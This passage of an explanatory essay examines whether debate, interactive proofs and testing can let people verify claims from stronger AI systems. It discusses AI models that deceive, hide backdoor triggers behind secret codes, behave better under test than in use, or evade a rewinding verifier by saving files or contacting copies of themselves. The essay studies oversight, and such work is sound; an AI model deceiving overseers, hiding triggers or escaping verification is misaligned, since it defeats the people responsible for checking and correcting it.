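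*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols without this weakness. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, which is not much more than the task itself takes. The honest debater still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. In exchange, the protocols cover only tasks that take polynomial time, or whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time once a debater proposes them.

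The steps of the task may include human judgements. In one example, a researcher wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She plans to find them, leave out those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Only a person can say what counts as a clear flaw. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, quoting the studies to justify each choice. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and people judge only that step, so they have to consider one study instead of, say, 400.

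At all the other steps, the debaters predict what a person would say, so the number of questions people have to answer stays the same however long the task is. After training, people don't have to answer any. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob reports a flaw.

People often disagree about what counts as a flaw, so another version of the protocol treats each human judgement as partly random. Alice might state that a rater would call a certain study flawed with probability 0.75. Each debater then picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the debate continues as though a rater had called the study flawed. As long as one debater picks at random, the other can't steer the result. If Bob thinks 0.75 is wrong, he can stop the debate, and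 raters then judge the study enough times to test Alice's figure.

This addresses a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. In a simulation with random steps, a dishonest Alice could choose a lucky outcome every time. No single step would look wrong, just as no single toss looks wrong when a coin lands heads 100 times in a row.

The number of ratings depends on how sensitive the final answer is to the raters' opinions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If the chance of a "yes" on each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most K points. The number of ratings grows as K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it can still be large. The protocol in the paper requires 192d² log 100 ratings of the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up, which is about 20 million even for K = 1. Theorists seldom try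 to keep such constants low, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants, so a practical protocol might need far fewer ratings.

Fragile tasks are a more basic problem. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, but if every step can change the result, K may be as large as T.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. With 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits: the 20 that identify Bob's gate, and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. The paper also proves that about log n bits are enough for every problem that polynomial-length debate can decide, where n is the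 size of the input. But the debaters again have unlimited computing power.

The theorems on doubly-efficient debate come closest to what Leike's plan requires, since an AI system could propose a piece of alignment research and defend it step by step. They apply when people could in principle confirm the argument by reading all of it carefully enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say so, and list as an open problem what to do when there is no argument of manageable length that people could follow. Their protocols could reduce years of checking to an afternoon, but they wouldn't help people judge a step they don't understand.

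### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results start with a question that has a correct answer. In Shamir's theorem, the formula determines that answer. In doubly-efficient debate, it is the result of following the instructions, with people answering the questions along the way. Scott Aaronson says that when OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022, it was especially keen on debate and wanted to know whether results like IP = PSPACE could help a weak verifier get the truth out of a much stronger AI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson points out that such theorems require a mathematical statement of the claim, and he asks whether stating "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" isn't about 90 per cent of the problem.

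Doubly-efficient debate makes this less severe because people don't have to formalise their judgements, but somebody still has to write instructions that lead to the right answer. For the safety assessment based on ten studies that share a doubtful assumption, the instructions might be to check each study for flaws and then count the sound ones. Alice could follow them perfectly and still reach a badly overconfident conclusion, and Bob would have no wrong step to point to. In the looser 2018 version, he could tell the judge about the shared assumption, but no theorem guarantees that the judge will give it the right weight. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* says that when a problem has no perfect answer, current theorems offer no guarantee and a debate "could output anything".

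The theorems also require an argument that can be divided into parts, so that the judge can decide the whole by checking one part. Long calculations and prime counts can be divided this way. Irving and colleagues note that judgements based on several lines of evidence can be too, if the evidence combines by something as simple as addition, but they aren't sure about other cases. One such case is evidence with correlated errors, where the value of each study depends on what the others assume.

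In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. They designed single-prover protocols for certain kinds of task. Doubly-efficient debate does allow the liar more computing power, but the honest debater must still predict human judgements very accurately and find the liar's mistake. Later work has found arguments whose flaws take far longer to find than to create. The judge must also answer the last question correctly, and a human judge may get it wrong.

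### Learning to win a debate

The theorems show that an honest strategy exists and beats every dishonest one, but the strategy is useful only if training finds it. A perfect strategy for chess also exists, although nobody knows it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work mostly ignored whether training would find the strategy and analysed the game as though the debaters already knew how the judge would rule.

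They also write that work on supervising stronger AI assumes people's true preferences are a function that assigns an answer to every situation, and that this function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. They keep this assumption, and in their model every possible judge validates exactly one answer to each question. They change what the debaters know, so that debaters know only that the judge belongs to some class of possible judges.

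In each round, a Proposer answers a new question, a Responder argues against that answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never learn the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

One of their examples has a single question with two possible answers, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. The first argument always leads the judge to the correct answer. The second leads the judge to adopt whatever answer the Responder gives. The debaters aren't told which argument is which. If the Proposer picks at random, it starts with the wrong answer and the second argument a quarter of the time. If the Responder then repeats the Proposer's answer, the Proposer wins, so it has no reason to change and stays wrong. Under the usual standard of minimising losses in the worst case, every Responder strategy is equally good, including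 this one, because a Proposer with the correct answer and the first argument can beat them all.

The fix in this example is to stop counting rounds the Responder could not have won. A Responder trained on this measure always contradicts the Proposer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls from at least a quarter of the rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

That doesn't always work. In another example, two opposed debaters can both do as well as possible on the improved measure and still be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. Almost every question in this example has the same answer, which the debaters could know from the start. But the Proposer's reward depends on whether its argument wins, and it can't use what it learned from earlier questions to predict which argument will win the next one.

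Mistakes by the judge do more damage here than in ordinary machine learning. In one family of problems, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts on average, the debaters make an average of at least 150 mistakes. In other families, each wrong verdict can cause many more mistakes.

Lechner and colleagues built these tiny examples to illustrate what can go wrong. They show that a guarantee about perfect play doesn't carry over to training without further argument, even when every question has a correct answer. A language model trained by debate may not fail in the same way.

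Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers should also look at training debaters to cooperate. In their model, cooperating debaters both want to find the truth, but AI systems that may be misaligned might not. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and decided against it. Nobody had a definition of honesty to reward, so the two systems could have agreed on consistent lies.

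## Whether anyone can check that a system has no dangerous flaw

When two debaters argue over whether a circuit has a smaller equivalent, Alice proposes one and Bob looks for an input on which it fails. Alice's claim covers every input, just as a claim that an AI system is safe covers every situation the system might encounter. Anyone who relies on the safety claim has to decide how much to conclude when nobody has found an exception.

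### One bad situation against all of them

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses, and the system suggests a lethal dose whenever a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds. One patient record is enough to demonstrate the flaw, but no single record could show that the system never suggests a lethal dose.

| Claim about a system M | Logical form | Problems with that form | What a checker can be given |
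|---|---|---|---|
| M has a dangerous flaw | There is a situation s in which M is unsafe | NP | The situation s |
| M has no dangerous flaw | For every situation s, M is safe in s | coNP | Perhaps nothing short |
| A safe design exists | There is a design M such that, for every s, M is safe in s | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | The design M, which still has to be checked in every situation |

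People who ask an AI system for a safe design are in the position described in the last row. The design alone doesn't show that it is safe, because they must still rule out every bad situation. The analogy with NP therefore suits the search for flaws much better than the search for safe systems. It would suit both if the AI system also supplied a short proof that its design was safe, since people would then only have to check the proof. But nobody knows whether such proofs exist for the systems people want to build.

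The comparison holds only in form. To place these claims in a complexity class, someone would have to write every situation as a string of limited length and supply a fast procedure that decides whether M behaved safely in it. Nobody has done either. The situations include some that M may bring about, and people may disagree about which outcomes are safe.

### Flaws that critics can and can't report

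Christiano replies that AI critics can search the situations, so people only have to confirm the flaws the critics report. He thinks security is hard to check almost entirely because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything. Critics as capable as the attacker can take over most of the defender's work.

Wentworth, who had argued that people wouldn't notice flaws they can't recognise, thought that a critic could correctly point out such a flaw and still convince nobody. He cited jury trials, which he considers wildly unreliable. If they are, there must be cases in which one lawyer correctly identifies the fault in another's argument and a typical juror can't tell. Christiano replied that what matters is whether a slightly superhuman AI could find such flaws, and that researchers can study this by trying to create some.

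A flaw may also be easy to confirm but practically impossible to find. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes a model whose catastrophic behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain 128-bit code. Anyone who has the code can demonstrate the flaw in seconds, but a critic who tried a trillion codes a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Reading the network might reveal the trigger sooner, if anyone could read it well enough, but otherwise even an honest critic would report nothing.

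A critic's silence is reassuring only if the critic would probably have found the flaw, would have reported it, and would have been believed. Christiano's proposal makes all three more likely for ordinary bugs, but it protects much less against a flaw that a capable system has deliberately hidden.

### Ciphers that nobody has proved secure

People already rely on claims of this kind in cryptography. AES, a standard cipher, protects much of the world's internet traffic, but nobody has proved that it is secure. An attacker who found a practical way to break it could easily demonstrate this by decrypting messages, whereas its security is a claim about every possible attack. A general proof that short keys can protect long messages from any fast attack would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a key that fits a known message. People trust AES because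 cryptographers have attacked it for more than two decades without finding a practical break.

In an online discussion of Leike's case for automating alignment research, one critic guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning to recognise a good cipher. Much of that learning effort went into discovering which kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. The reply was that recognising good ciphers, and attacks on them, is still easier than inventing either. The two views are compatible. Cryptographers can reuse what they learn about testing one cipher on many others, but a young field has to acquire that knowledge first, and alignment researchers are still learning which attacks to try.

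AES also has advantages that AI models lack. Its design is short, public and unchanged since its adoption in 2001, whereas developers often replace a model within months. Cryptographers can attack their own copy of AES, and any attack that works on it will work on the original, but a model may behave differently in a test than in use. A cipher has no goals and can't predict which attacks its examiners are likely to try. A long record of failed attacks would be good evidence about a model too, but nobody has had time to compile one for the newest systems.

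### One property that nobody can check

Wentworth argues that a single vital property that is hard to check can block safe delegation, even if most properties are easy to check. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he suggests two candidates besides strategic deception: whether the system builds another AI, and whether it extends concepts such as "human" and "dead" to new cases as people would.

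A commenter named Mark replied that strategic deception takes many forms, rather than being a single property to be checked all at once. He argued that people can detect some of these forms, so each check gives some evidence about whether the system is dangerous. Another commenter asked whether screening out the detectable forms would also keep out the rest, and guessed that Mark would put the chance of this above 30 per cent and Wentworth below 5 per cent.

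Mark was less optimistic than that guess suggested. He thought screening would add little if developers were determined to build a powerful system whatever they found. He put more hope in learning how often a training process produces deceptive models, then changing the process or stopping. The other commenter doubted companies would stop, and thought a company would more likely than not knowingly deploy many deceptive systems.

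As an invented example of partial checking, suppose one in five newly trained models is deceptive, and the checks catch 60 per cent of deceptive models while passing every honest one. Out of 100 models, 80 honest and 8 deceptive ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 9 per cent chance of being deceptive, less than half the original 20 per cent. But if a company deploys ten models that pass, one after another, the chance that at least one is deceptive is still 61 per cent, compared with 89 per cent without checks.

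These figures apply only if the company discards every model it catches. If it instead retrains those models until they pass, and the retraining only teaches them to hide their deception better, all 20 deceptive models pass and the risk returns to 20 per cent. Mark's position depends on developers responding to a failed check by changing how they train models.

Mark is right that partial checks can improve the odds. Wentworth's argument shows only that good results on the easy properties may leave most of the danger in place. He thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work to AI, although he doesn't expect it to work in most cases. The dispute is therefore partly about how much risk is acceptable, since a one-in-ten chance of failure would be excellent for an ordinary research project but terrible for a system that could kill everyone.

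### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers think mathematics has already settled whether people can check for dangerous flaws. They usually begin with Rice's theorem (1953), which extends Turing's result about halting to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No algorithm can decide whether any given program will ever email a company's passwords to a stranger. Suppose an algorithm R could. To find out whether a program q halts, someone could write a new program that runs q in isolation, so that q can't send anything, and then emails the passwords to a stranger once q has finished. The new program leaks the passwords exactly when q halts, so R's answer for the new program would reveal whether q halts. Since no algorithm can determine that for every q, R can't exist.

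The theorem covers only what programs do, not how they are written, so an algorithm can decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. It also assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. Most importantly, like Turing's theorem, it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers have written sorting programs and proved that they work on every list.

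### Papers that claim alignment can't be certified

Agarwal (2026) opens *No Certificate for Alignment* with the sorting example and asks whether anyone could be as certain about AI. Agarwal argues that no procedure can simultaneously be sound (certifying no misaligned system), complete (rejecting no aligned one) and tractable (running in polynomial time).

For neural networks, this follows from an established result if P ≠ NP. Even for simple networks, deciding whether some input violates a given rule is NP-complete, so deciding whether no input violates it is coNP-complete. For architectures that can simulate any program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, but acknowledges that it doesn't apply to today's language models because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision.

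Agarwal's other main argument is weaker. It assumes that a fast verifier can learn about a system only by trying a limited number of inputs. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no such input can't tell them apart. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. The argument therefore applies only to verifiers that test a system from the outside.

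An experiment in the same paper illustrates the difference. Agarwal trained a small network with 32 hidden units, then used interval bound propagation to check that its output stayed above 0.5. This method calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take, then uses those ranges to work out the ranges of the next units. For example, if x and y both lie between 0.5 and 1, then 2x − y + 1 must lie between 1 and 2.5. That one calculation covers infinitely many inputs. The method certified up to 49 per cent of the intended region, but its ranges became too wide to certify 64 per cent. The method is sound and fast but incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a safe network.

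Yao offers several proofs that alignment is impossible. The most solid one turns a logical formula into a policy (a rule for how a system acts). The policy acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest, so it is always safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Checking whether such a policy is always safe is therefore coNP-complete, though a single input on which it acts unsafely is enough to prove that it isn't.

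Yao adds that the proof covers the failure rates society will demand, such as one in a billion, but it covers that rate only when the inputs are small. With 30 true-or-false variables, there are 1,073,741,824 possible inputs, so a policy that fails on one of them meets the standard, and the proof no longer applies. With 29 variables the proof applies, but a computer can try all 537 million inputs.

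Yao's other proofs have more serious problems:

- One claims that safe networks have zero volume among all possible networks, so training would almost never reach one. A network counts as safe if it keeps a required margin from its decision boundary, and the proof assumes that this margin changes continuously with the network's weights. But if the required margin is 0.05 and a network has 0.10, every sufficiently small change to its weights leaves it safe. The safe networks around it therefore do fill some volume. In Yao's own simulation, which used a looser standard of safety, 0.372 per cent of 50,000 random policies passed, or 186 of them.
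- Another claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. A technique that replaces every policy with one that always refuses to act is a counterexample if refusing is safe. It would be useless, but the theorem doesn't require a technique to preserve usefulness.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which answers a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to build only AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a computer could in principle check any one finite system by exhaustive search. This is little practical help, since even 1,000 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰¹ states. The paper then cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in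 all finite structures. But a developer needs a guarantee about one design, not a method for deciding every such statement, and the proofs about sorting programs already cover lists of every finite length.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can predict in every case whether a safe program will still be safe after an arbitrary rewrite. Developers could instead require a new proof of safety before each change takes effect. Gumbau Mezquita considers this option but regards the delay as a sacrifice.

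It also argues that supervising AI with more AI can't help, because a weaker supervisor would see only part of the system's behaviour and an equally powerful one would need checking itself. The claim about weaker supervisors assumes that a checker can only sample behaviour, because nobody can inspect infinitely many cases. But a checker can read a one-line program that always prints "no" and know what it will do on every input. Interactive proofs also let a weak verifier check claims by a much stronger prover, provided the claims are exact.

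*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites both Agarwal and Yao but concludes, more cautiously, that their results make a general procedure for certifying alignment across open-ended conditions unlikely. According to the paper, these results concern worst cases and don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

### Systems built to be checked

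None of these papers refutes the reply that designers can choose systems they know how to check. Just as a programmer can reject any program they can't prove halts, designers can reject any system they can't verify. Formally, they would search for a design together with a short proof that it has no dangerous flaw.

But nobody knows how to build a highly capable AI system this way. Agarwal suggests exact verification for components such as embedded controllers and classifiers with a limited range of inputs. A network with 32 hidden units is far smaller than a language model with many billions of weights. If developers can get the abilities they want only from systems too complicated to verify, choosing a simpler design will mean giving up those abilities. That would be a limit of current engineering that a better method could remove, whereas no method can get around Rice's theorem.

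Developers can also put a small, checkable component around a model they can't check. For example, they could prove that a payment program never transfers more than £100 without a person's approval, whatever input the model sends it. This works well when the danger lies in a specific action, but it helps much less with automated alignment research, where the research itself may be misleading. A program that controls payments or network access can't check whether a paper's conclusion is true.

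### Three million clean trials

Without a proof, developers can test a system many times and estimate how often it fails. Suppose each trial has an independent chance p of failure. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below one in a million, developers need enough clean trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would have produced such a run at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

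n ≈ ln 20 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 2,996,000.

A million trials without a failure would not be enough to rule out a dangerous flaw, because a system that fails on average once in a million trials has a 37 per cent chance of passing them all.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
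| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

Running 1,000 copies in parallel would reduce the 95 years to about 35 days, so the number of trials need not be an obstacle when a computer can run the task quickly. If one trial fails, developers need about 4.7 million trials in total, rather than 3 million, to support the same one-in-a-million claim. Even very low failure rates may be too high for a system in heavy use. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second and failing once per billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days.

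The calculation also requires trials that resemble real use. Suppose developers test only ordinary requests, but 1 per cent of real requests are of an unusual kind on which the system fails once in 1,000 times. Those requests alone produce an overall failure rate of one in 100,000, ten times the limit, and three million clean trials on ordinary requests would not reveal it. Attackers can raise the rate further by repeating a rare request that works.

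A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, adding trials reduces the estimate's margin of error but does not remove this bias.

Testing also depends on noticing the failures that occur. If the people or programs judging the trials recognise only one failure in ten, three million apparently clean trials support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100,000, not one in a million. For some failures, such as a model seizing control of the company that built it, no realistic trial is possible.

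## Whether human judgement can serve as the verifier

When no realistic test exists for a failure, people have to judge whatever other evidence they can get. Shamir's theorem would help if a person's judgement could replace the formula that his verifier evaluates at the end. A person is what theorists call an oracle, a source that answers questions through a process others can't inspect.

### A person is not a polynomial

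Shamir's verifier has to test claims at values such as a = 10, which a human reviewer can't do if the claim depends on her opinion of an experiment. Suppose a string of ones and zeros describes the experiment, recording whether it had a control group, whether it was blinded, and so on, and the reviewer says whether she trusts the result. She can answer when the entry for "control group" is 1 or 0, but an entry of 10 doesn't describe any experiment she could judge.

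The verifier could try to fill in the missing values using a polynomial that matches all the reviewer's yes-or-no answers. That polynomial has a definite value at 10, but computing it generally requires all her answers. She would have to answer 8 questions with three features and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ with 100 features. The prover could supply the value instead, but the verifier couldn't check it.

A theorem relativises if it still holds when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and theorists proved in 1994 that it fails for almost every random oracle. UK AISI's alignment team therefore adopted a rule of thumb, quoted by Chen and colleagues, that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The rule makes sense when people are the verifiers, because nobody knows what sort of function human judgement is. It matters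 less when the verifier is a program such as Lean, whose code anyone can read.

Debate passes this test because the human judge only has to answer questions about real statements, never about a = 10. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE therefore works with any oracle. However, debate requires a second AI system that has both the incentive and the ability to expose the first one's mistakes.

### One false judgement in 10,000

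Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no cleverer protocol makes the second system unnecessary for every computation. They considered computations that query an oracle with random answers. For any number of steps t, some t-step computation can't be checked by any verifier whose number of queries grows more slowly than t. This remains true if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if the protocol only has to stop cheating provers with limited resources. A verifier can always repeat the whole computation, but then the prover hasn't saved it any queries.

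Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 human judgements and is wrong if any of them is false. A dishonest prover reports 9,999 correctly and lies about one. A verifier that asks people about 100 randomly chosen judgements has a 1 per cent chance of finding the lie, and would have to ask about 9,500 to have a 95 per cent chance. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Bob would name the false judgement, and people would check that one.

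In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the conclusion above can change only if more than 1 per cent of the 10,000 judgements are false. A prover who wants to pass off a wrong conclusion now has to lie at least 101 times. The chance that 300 random checks miss every lie is at most

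0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

so the verifier catches the cheat about 95 per cent of the time. The number of checks depends on the share of false judgements needed and not on the total. With ten million judgements and the same 1 per cent threshold, 300 checks would still do.

The verifier must also know that the conclusion follows from the judgements. In the protocol, the prover lists every question and its answer, and shows the verifier only the entries the verifier requests. Once the answers are fixed, the rest of the computation contains no oracle, so older kinds of interactive proof can check it. But when later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest prover could adjust the list to suit whichever entries the verifier picks. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send checksums, short summaries that fix the list's contents, before the checking starts.

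They also found a single-prover protocol in which the verifier needs only one query, provided the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be converted into that form because someone holds all its entries, but human judgement can't be converted the same way because nobody holds all the answers a person would give.

### Restoring the prover from a save point

Checksums are necessary because a prover remembers what the verifier has already asked. An AI system need not remember, because its operator can save its state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) uses this to simplify the protocol. The verifier asks about one entry in the prover's list, restores the prover to the moment just after it made the list, and asks about another. The prover can't tailor its second answer to the first question because it has no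 record of that question.

The method still requires a robust computation, but the honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the length of the computation. After a one-time preparation, the verifier's work depends on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is. The protocol also needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues doubt that it is prudent to base AI oversight on unproven cryptographic assumptions now that AI systems have reportedly refuted the exponential time hypothesis.

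They tested the protocol with an image classifier in place of a human judge, on computations that used between 256 and about 67 million of its answers. The verifier needed a median of about 76 answers, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false output. Random checks of 76 answers achieve that error rate only if a false output requires roughly 30 per cent of the answers to be wrong, so the test computations were probably very robust. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the same error rate would take about 2,800 checks, which is still very few compared with 67 million.

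The guarantee no longer holds if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can save a file, post a message or contact another copy of itself could leave a record of the earlier questions. The protocol therefore suits a model running in a sealed environment much better than an agent doing research with internet access.

### Whether alignment arguments are robust

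Chen and colleagues think it is natural to expect robustness when people supply the judgements, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that would change if a few of their answers changed isn't very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people, could make many tasks robust.

Some claims in alignment research can survive a few errors of judgement. If 80 per cent of 500 sound experiments found that a training method reduced deception, misjudging a few of them wouldn't change what most of them found. But the claim "this model has no dangerous flaw" is false if the model is dangerous in one situation out of millions, and a proof fails if one essential line is wrong. A safety assessment built on ten studies that share an assumption is less robust than it looks, because a single wrong judgement about that assumption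 can undo it.

The Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, expects most computations in practice to have at least one such weak point. For example, researchers may have to spell out what a question means before they collect evidence on it. If they get the meaning wrong, even good evidence will address the wrong question. People could give these weak points most of their attention if they knew where to find them. The fund also hopes for a version of error correction, which in computing makes reliable machines from unreliable parts, but it lists error correction for arguments in ordinary language as an open problem.

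A single false step can invalidate an otherwise good argument, and spot checks cannot be relied on to find it. Developers would then need debate, with an opposing debater who can find the false step.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The original debate theorem assumes Bob has unlimited computing power, so he finds the false step wherever it is. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people acted as the debaters on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

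Their recipe starts with an answer that may be wrong. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that this claim supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, he has either arrived at something true or accumulated so many false assumptions that he can easily defend a false answer, even if he doesn't know which assumptions are false.

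An honest debater may be sure that his opponent's conclusion is wrong and still be able to say only that each step has a small chance of being mistaken. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step that is checked turns out to be fine. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments. With less than half of each expanded, the arguments already had around 30 nodes, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident at the end points to favour the honest side. If an argument needs 100 steps and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37 per cent.

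Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything for which a human-understandable argument exists, however long. They came to think that if debaters have realistic limits, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what the judge can verify from PSPACE to MA, a class much like NP in which the verifier can also use randomness. This removes most of what debate seemed to add to the original analogy. They also believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument short enough or robust enough to check this way.

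### What the example of primes shows

The usual example is whether a large number is prime. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number created as a factoring challenge. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can show with a fast test that RSA-2048 is composite, so she knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if she could always tell which, she could factor the number by repeating the process.

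This example is weaker than it looks, because primes have short certificates. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 how to write one for any prime. The certificate for 31 consists of the number 3 and the factorisation 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. A checker confirms that 3³⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31, whereas 3¹⁵, 3¹⁰ and 3⁶ leave 30, 25 and 16. This pattern is possible only if 31 is prime. For larger primes, the certificate must also show that the factors are prime, but its length remains polynomial in the number of digits.

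A judge could therefore refuse to hear about ranges of possible factors and demand a certificate of primality, which nobody could produce for RSA-2048. The honest debater can give the judge a number that makes the fast test fail, which proves that RSA-2048 is composite without revealing a factor. Both possible answers have short evidence, so this question doesn't need a debate. The problem arises when a debater can divide up his claim however he likes and his opponent has to find the false piece.

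Barnes and Christiano say they don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that failing to find a factor means little, while failing to find a mistake in a short proof means a lot. They are concerned because of the physics arguments, for which they found no comparable way to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. Most claims in alignment research have the same problem. A judge can demand a certificate only when somebody knows what one would look like, and Pratt's method works because numbers have a structure that claims about a model's motives lack.

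### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim until they reach a question people can judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.

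A simplified version of one round shows how this helps. Alice claims that a composite number is prime and divides its possible factors into ten ranges. Exactly one range contains a factor, but neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each range a 90 per cent chance of being free of factors, but he is certain that at least one contains a factor. If Alice picks a range and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. If she knew which range held the factor, she could profit from Bob's estimate, but then her argument wouldn't be obfuscated.

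Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who can keep her from profiting on average, using a limited multiple of her computing power. An honest Alice can also win, on two conditions:

- She must be able to answer every subclaim that could come up, so her argument can't rely on steps that she doesn't know to be true.
- Her argument must be stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

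Alice loses if her argument is true but fails the stability condition, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error. An honest Alice therefore couldn't use the ten ranges to defend a number that really is prime. She would have to find a stable argument, and some true claims may not have an efficient one.

The theorem alone doesn't make the method practical. The bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The reward that the theorem guarantees an honest Alice shrinks with every level of the argument. For ρ = 4 and ten levels, it is about one four-millionth of the largest possible reward for the final human judgement. These are worst-case bounds, and trained systems might do much better.

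An early version of the theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction. The Alignment Project points out that the theorems still assume everyone knows which parts of an argument are unstable, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### How sensitive an argument may be

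The three researchers who fixed the theorem then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue with that.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do, the claim can fail only if at least 17 of those 66 are false. In that case, Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one by checking a single paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false paper is enough to overturn it. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure, so the rules let him reject the argument.

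The chances multiply when each paper's correctness depends on a further argument of the same kind. The last column of the table shows roughly how many times people would have to repeat a five-level debate to expect to catch a false claim once. They would need about three times as many repetitions for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

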